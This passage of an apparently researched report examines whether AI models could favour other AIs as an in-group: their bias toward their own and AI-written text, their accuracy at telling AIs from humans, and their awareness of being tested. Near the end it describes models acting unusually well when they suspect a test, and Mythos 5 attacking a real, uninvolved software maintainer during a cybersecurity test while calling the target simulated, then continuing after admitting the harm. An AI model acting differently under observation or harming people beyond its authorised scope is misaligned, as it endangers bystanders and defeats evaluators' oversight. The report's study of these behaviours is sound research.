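Without labels, the models did not measurably favour their own sets after the researchers adjusted for set quality and each judge's strictness. This result excludes two judges that barely distinguished between sets, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two neighbouring scores. Including them produced an advantage of 0.18 points for the models' own sets, but another analysis of all ten judges found no significant self-preference. The sets did contain evidence of which model chose them,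 since a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

A set scored about 4.9 on average when Chae and colleagues described it as "your own selection" and about 4.5 when they attributed it to "another language model". Whether the label was true made almost no difference. However, the researchers had matched the sets so that each judge had already given them similar scores without labels, so the real source could have little effect on the scores. The unlabelled test is therefore better evidence about the effect of real authorship, and the labelled test about the effect of stated authorship.

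Chae and colleagues compared a model with other models, not with people, and neither their experiment nor Haverals and Martin's involved purchases. To test recognition in the marketplace directly, researchers could show current models the product descriptions under three conditions: with no author labels, with true labels and with false labels. They could also include AI descriptions written in a rough, human-like style and human descriptions polished by a model. If models chose the polished descriptions even when they misjudged the author, style would explain their choices better than recognition would.

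### Favouring AI as a subject

Models can also favour AI as a field to study, work in or invest in. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for the five best options in investment, study, careers or start-ups. Something related to AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. They don't call this a bias, because there is no correct rate at which to recommend AI and they had asked what was most promising at the moment.

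The models overestimated actual salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to the AI-related one raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the real difference within the matched pairs was 2.7%. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

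None of these tasks involved competing authors. The job title changed what the text was about, not who had written it, whereas Laurito and colleagues compared a human-written and an AI-written text about the same item. The two biases could conflict. If a model with both biases had to choose between a human-written advertisement for a machine-learning course and an AI-written one for a nursing course, one bias would favour the first and the other the second. A count of how often models recommend AI products therefore can't show whether they prefer AI sellers, unless people and models have written about the same products.

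## Whether detection this accurate could support an in-group distinction

To treat AIs as its in-group and humans as its out-group, an agent has to tell the two kinds of partner apart, count itself among the AIs, and treat the two kinds differently. An agent can like AI-written product descriptions or recommend careers in AI without knowing whether anyone it deals with is an AI. The detection experiments bear mainly on the ability to tell partners apart, and their results vary widely with the judge and the task.

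### The results side by side

| Judge | Task | Accuracy | Humans called AI | AIs called AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Single transcripts, all AI witnesses | 36.4% | 65.2% | About 38% |
| GPT-4 | Single transcripts, Dragon as the only AI | 32% | 65.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | Single transcripts | 49% | About 8% | About 25% |
| Seven models from 2024 and 2025 | Questioning a hidden witness | Not reported | At most 44% | 3 tests in total |
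| Two models in the Lancaster pilot | Questioning on a mock dating app | 50% | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Agents on four small open models | Group chat | 46.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nine models | Spoken dialogues | 45.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-4 | News articles | About 69% | Almost none | About 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Prose in documents | 94% | Almost none | About 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pairs of transcripts, no persona prompt | 95.8% | 4.2% | 95.8% |
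| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pairs of transcripts, persona prompt | 59.0% | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Pairs of transcripts, no persona prompt | 93.4% | 6.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Pairs of transcripts, persona prompt | 57.6% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

The 44% figure depends on the assumption that the seven models answered "human" whenever they thought it more likely than not, and the 88% figure on the assumption that half the documents contained AI prose. The paired task of Hager and colleagues forced a choice, so answering "human" by default was impossible, and both shares for that task can be calculated from the accuracy alone.

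In the transcripts of Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4 called people AIs far more often than it called AIs AIs. The two models in the Lancaster pilot defaulted to "human" and never answered "AI". GPT-4o also rarely answered "AI", but it was more likely to do so about an AI than about a person. The seven interrogators in *When machines judge humanness* found nearly everyone human, and found the AIs more human than the people.

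The group-chat agents in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* were also biased towards "human", although they recognised some AIs. The speech judges in *Human or Machine?* erred in different ways. Several labelled most dialogues human, one labelled most of them machine, and another performed close to chance.

An agent that favoured AIs would rarely find anyone to favour if it assumed by default that it was talking to a human. If it instead tended to mistake humans for AIs and AIs for humans, it would mostly favour people.

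### What a bonus for AIs would do

Suppose an agent treats every partner equally well, except that it gives a bonus *b* to those it labels AI. The bonus could be points, a discount or extra trust. If the agent labels a share *t* of real AIs and a share *f* of real humans as AI, an AI receives *bt* on average and a human receives *bf*, so

advantage of real AIs over real humans = *b*(*t* − *f*).

The two pass rates also differ by *t* − *f*, so the advantage equals *b* × (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). At 50% balanced accuracy, the bonus gives neither kind an advantage, and below 50% it gives humans one.

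For GPT-4's verdicts on Dragon and real people, *t* = 0.291 and *f* = 0.652. The advantage is *b*(0.291 − 0.652) = −0.361*b*, so humans would gain 0.361*b* more on average than the AIs the agent meant to reward. If half its partners were people and half were Dragon, people would receive 69% of the bonuses.

The next table applies the formula to several judges with a bonus of 10 points.

| Judge and partners | Average bonus to AIs | Average bonus to humans | Advantage of AIs |
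|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, people and Dragon | 2.9 | 6.5 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4, people and all AI witnesses | 3.8 | 6.5 | −2.7 |
| Lancaster models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 0.8 | +1.7 |
| Opus 4.6, AIs with a persona | 5.9 | 4.1 | +1.8 |
| Opus 4.6, AIs without a persona | 9.6 | 0.4 | +9.2 |

The formula assumes that the agent gives the full bonus or nothing. An agent could instead scale the bonus by the probability it assigns to its partner being an AI. The seven interrogators put that probability at 12% on average for AIs and 22% for humans, so humans would gain 0.10*b* more than AIs.

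It also assumes that nobody reacts to the bonus. If they knew about it, AIs would have a reason to stop posing as human, and people would have a reason to let a model write their messages. Either change would alter *t* or *f*.

Another assumption is that the rates measured in a test hold in ordinary use. The Opus 4.6 figures come from comparing two conversations, but an agent usually has only one to judge. Hager and colleagues tested the commercial detector GPTZero both ways. It judged 89.4% of pairs correctly when it saw only the witnesses' messages, but classified only 77.4% of individual dialogues correctly.

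A simple statistical model predicts a drop of roughly this size. If a judge's scores for humans and AIs follow bell curves of equal width, and it sets its threshold halfway between them, then

accuracy on single conversations = Φ(*z* / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is the value for which Φ(*z*) equals the accuracy on pairs. The model predicts 81% for GPTZero, a little above the true figure. For Opus 4.6 it predicts 89% against AIs without a persona and 56% against those with one, which would reduce the AIs' advantage on a 10-point bonus from 9.2 to 7.8 and from 1.8 to 1.3. These are optimistic estimates, since Opus 4.6 might have a human default that the paired task concealed.

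The proportion of AIs among an agent's partners affects who ends up in the supposed in-group, though not the average advantage. Suppose an agent correctly identifies 89% of humans and 89% of AIs, and one in ten of its partners is an AI. Among 1,000 partners, it would correctly label 89 AIs and wrongly label 99 humans as AIs, so more than half of its "AI" group would be human.

### Which side the agent counts itself on

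An agent can correctly label every partner as human or AI and still not regard the AIs as its own group. The closest measurement is of whether a model can recognise a copy of itself, which is a narrower question. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* also reports a larger run of that experiment, with 2,160 games instead of ten per pair of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Opus 4.6 77% and Sonnet 4.6 68%, while the other six models scored between 45% and 58%.

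By the same calculation as before, the nine models accepted about 84% of genuine copies and 63% of imitators. A model that gave a bonus *b* to apparent copies of itself would therefore favor real copies over imitators by 0.21*b* on average, but its in-group would still include most imitators.

The researchers also repeated some games with instructions that ruled out questions about identity and style. Most results hardly changed, but those with Opus 4.6 as the interrogator were among the ones that changed most. Opus may therefore recognise its own kind partly by style, which an imitator can copy.

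A persona prompt could lead the agent to treat humans as its in-group. The models in the Lancaster pilot were playing people on a dating app, and the agents in the points experiment by Wang and colleagues had the profiles of school pupils. An agent that took such a role seriously might give its bonus to partners it labelled human, which would change the advantage of AIs to *b*(*f* − *t*). With GPT-4's figures, Dragon would then have an advantage of 0.361*b* over real people, because the agent would have misjudged both itself and its partners.

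Some models may give other AIs no in-group bonus (*b* = 0), and better detection wouldn't create one. Experiments that supplied the labels found different signs for *b*. Models followed a wrong majority more often when its members were labelled AI, but they preferred literary texts labelled human. The agents of Wang and colleagues showed no bias against a supposedly human group, and some of the newest models ignored arbitrary group labels.

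### Partners that don't hide what they are

GPT-4's 0.361 is probably a poor estimate for AIs in general, because it comes from the AI that was hardest to recognise in the 2023 game, and most AIs aren't trying to pass for human. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised more than nine in ten of the AIs that had no persona prompt, and both recognised ELIZA every time.

Research on simulated users suggests the same. Developers often have one model play the customer while they train or test another. In *TRACER* (2026), human annotators compared a real user's dialogue with a simulated one based on the same profile. They identified the real one over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, when the simulator was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the role. So whether people can recognise a simulated user depends much less on the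 model's size than on how its developers prepared it.

*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar comparison for users played by Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.5. A judge's accuracy at telling them apart from real users differed from 50% by 42 to 49 percentage points. That probably means 92% to 99% accuracy, but the measure ignores direction, so a judge that was wrong 92% to 99% of the time would get the same score. If an agent used these judgments to hand out a bonus, the direction would determine who received it.

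The objection is weaker for models that have to question their partners. The seven interrogators missed almost all the AIs, including those with minimal prompts, and the Lancaster judges missed AIs at every level of prompting. Stronger models may do better, but success at detecting AIs by reading someone else's interrogation doesn't show that they would detect them by asking their own questions.

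Some partners need no detecting because the system labels them or they state what they are. Suppose a share *s* of both humans and AIs carry truthful labels, and the agent judges the rest as badly as GPT-4 judged people and Dragon. Then

advantage of AIs = *b*[*s* − 0.361(1 − *s*)].

The advantage becomes positive once *s* passes about 27%, and reaches the full *b* when every partner has a label. Truthful labels for a minority of partners could therefore outweigh even GPT-4's errors. But a model that relies on labels will also be misled by false ones. Haverals and Martin changed models' choices by swapping the labels on two texts, and an agent that rewarded partners for being labeled as AIs would be easy to deceive.

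### Preferences that need no detection, and better detectors

The preference for AI-written product descriptions doesn't require a model to detect who wrote them, but the formula can describe it too. If a model favors polished prose, *t* and *f* become the shares of AI and human texts that it finds polished. Human sellers could lose as much as if the model had discriminated against them on purpose.

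A preference for AI-written text doesn't make AIs an in-group, because a person can get the same advantage by having a model rewrite their advertisement. Telling people this would remove much of their disadvantage, whereas a model that favoured AI authors themselves would keep discriminating against people as long as it could recognise them.

Better judges would make a real in-group more feasible. Opus 4.6's 77.9% on all the transcript pairs is far above GPT-4's 48.3%. An agent could also use a separate detector such as GPTZero, which did about equally well whether or not the AI had a persona prompt. The casual student persona that lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy to 59% therefore gave little protection against GPTZero. GPTZero was weak on ELIZA, recognising it in only 59% of pairs, perhaps because it had learned what language models sound like and ELIZA isn't one.

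A detector that works on one generation of AI witnesses may fail on another. Rathi and colleagues classified 69% of their witnesses correctly with curvature, using the small model OPT-125m to score the text. When Hager and colleagues applied the same type of detector, with the same scoring model, to conversations with newer AIs, it was right only 46.3% of the time. The best language-model judges haven't been properly tested on newer AIs, because the judges were themselves newer than the AIs they judged.

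### Whether models raise the question unasked

In all the experiments in the first table, researchers asked for a verdict. An agent selling a sofa or fixing a program has to consider the question without being asked. Most research on what models notice unasked is about a related question, whether they realise that someone is testing them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates unprompted awareness, where a model mentions a test in its reasoning or output, from prompted awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use when asked.

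Developers have reported unprompted awareness of being tested in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model recognised many tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". The programmer Simon Willison quotes a similar passage about Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested on three kinds of scenario involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model showed clear signs of awareness in all three. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it didn't think they reliably showed how the model would behave in reality.

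A model that detects a test has not necessarily detected an AI user, since people also test models. An AI user can also be a genuine customer, such as another company's purchasing agent. In automated audits, the conversation is a test and the user is an AI, because one model plays both the user and the simulated environment for another. Even then, a model that suspects a test may be reacting to an implausible murder plot rather than to the way the user writes.

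A post on the forum LessWrong, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, suggests that models may identify some audits by noticing that no human wrote the prompts. The researchers built generators whose prompts were hard to distinguish from real users' prompts, but giving one of these generators to the model that ran the audits didn't make the audits more realistic.

Realistic surroundings helped more. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used a "realism win rate", in which 50% would mean that audits looked as realistic as real use. Supplying the auditor with genuine system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), having the auditor criticise and revise each of its turns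 raised the rate from 10% to 26% for audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model remarked less often that it was being tested. The auditor's behaviour evidently matters, but these experiments don't separate the effect of the simulated user from that of everything else the auditor makes up.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) measured several of these suspicions separately by examining the reasoning of eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24% and the other models in fewer than 10%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether it would misbehave, in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. A model can therefore have the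 ability to recognise a test but rarely mention it in its reasoning.

The investigation began with an incident in which Mythos 5 did bring up the nature of its targets, and got it wrong. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, it attacked the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test, and referred to its targets as "personas". When questioned later, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same kind of file.

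Mythos 5 had mistaken a human for a simulation, and it justified continuing its attack by claiming that the target was simulated. A model can thus take "AI" to mean "not a real person, so nobody gets hurt" instead of "one of us", in which case *b* would be negative. An agent that reasoned this way would treat AIs worse than humans, and would treat humans badly whenever it took them for AIs.

Correcting the label didn't reliably change the behaviour either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it still attacked in every observed run with all 16 additions. Five other models also frequently attacked when they said it would do harm. The bonus formula assumes that an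 agent acts on the verdict it would give if asked, but these models often didn't.

The formula needs another term for an agent that doesn't always consider whether its partner is an AI. If it considers this with probability *q*, with human and AI partners alike, the advantage of AIs shrinks to *bq*(*t* − *f*). If an agent with Opus 4.6's best accuracy considered this in one conversation out of 20, a 10-point bonus would become an average advantage of less than half a point. But *q* may be higher than a model's remarks suggest. Anthropic expected Haiku 4.5 to have a high level of awareness that it didn't put into words, and an agent could likewise adjust to an AI partner without mentioning it.
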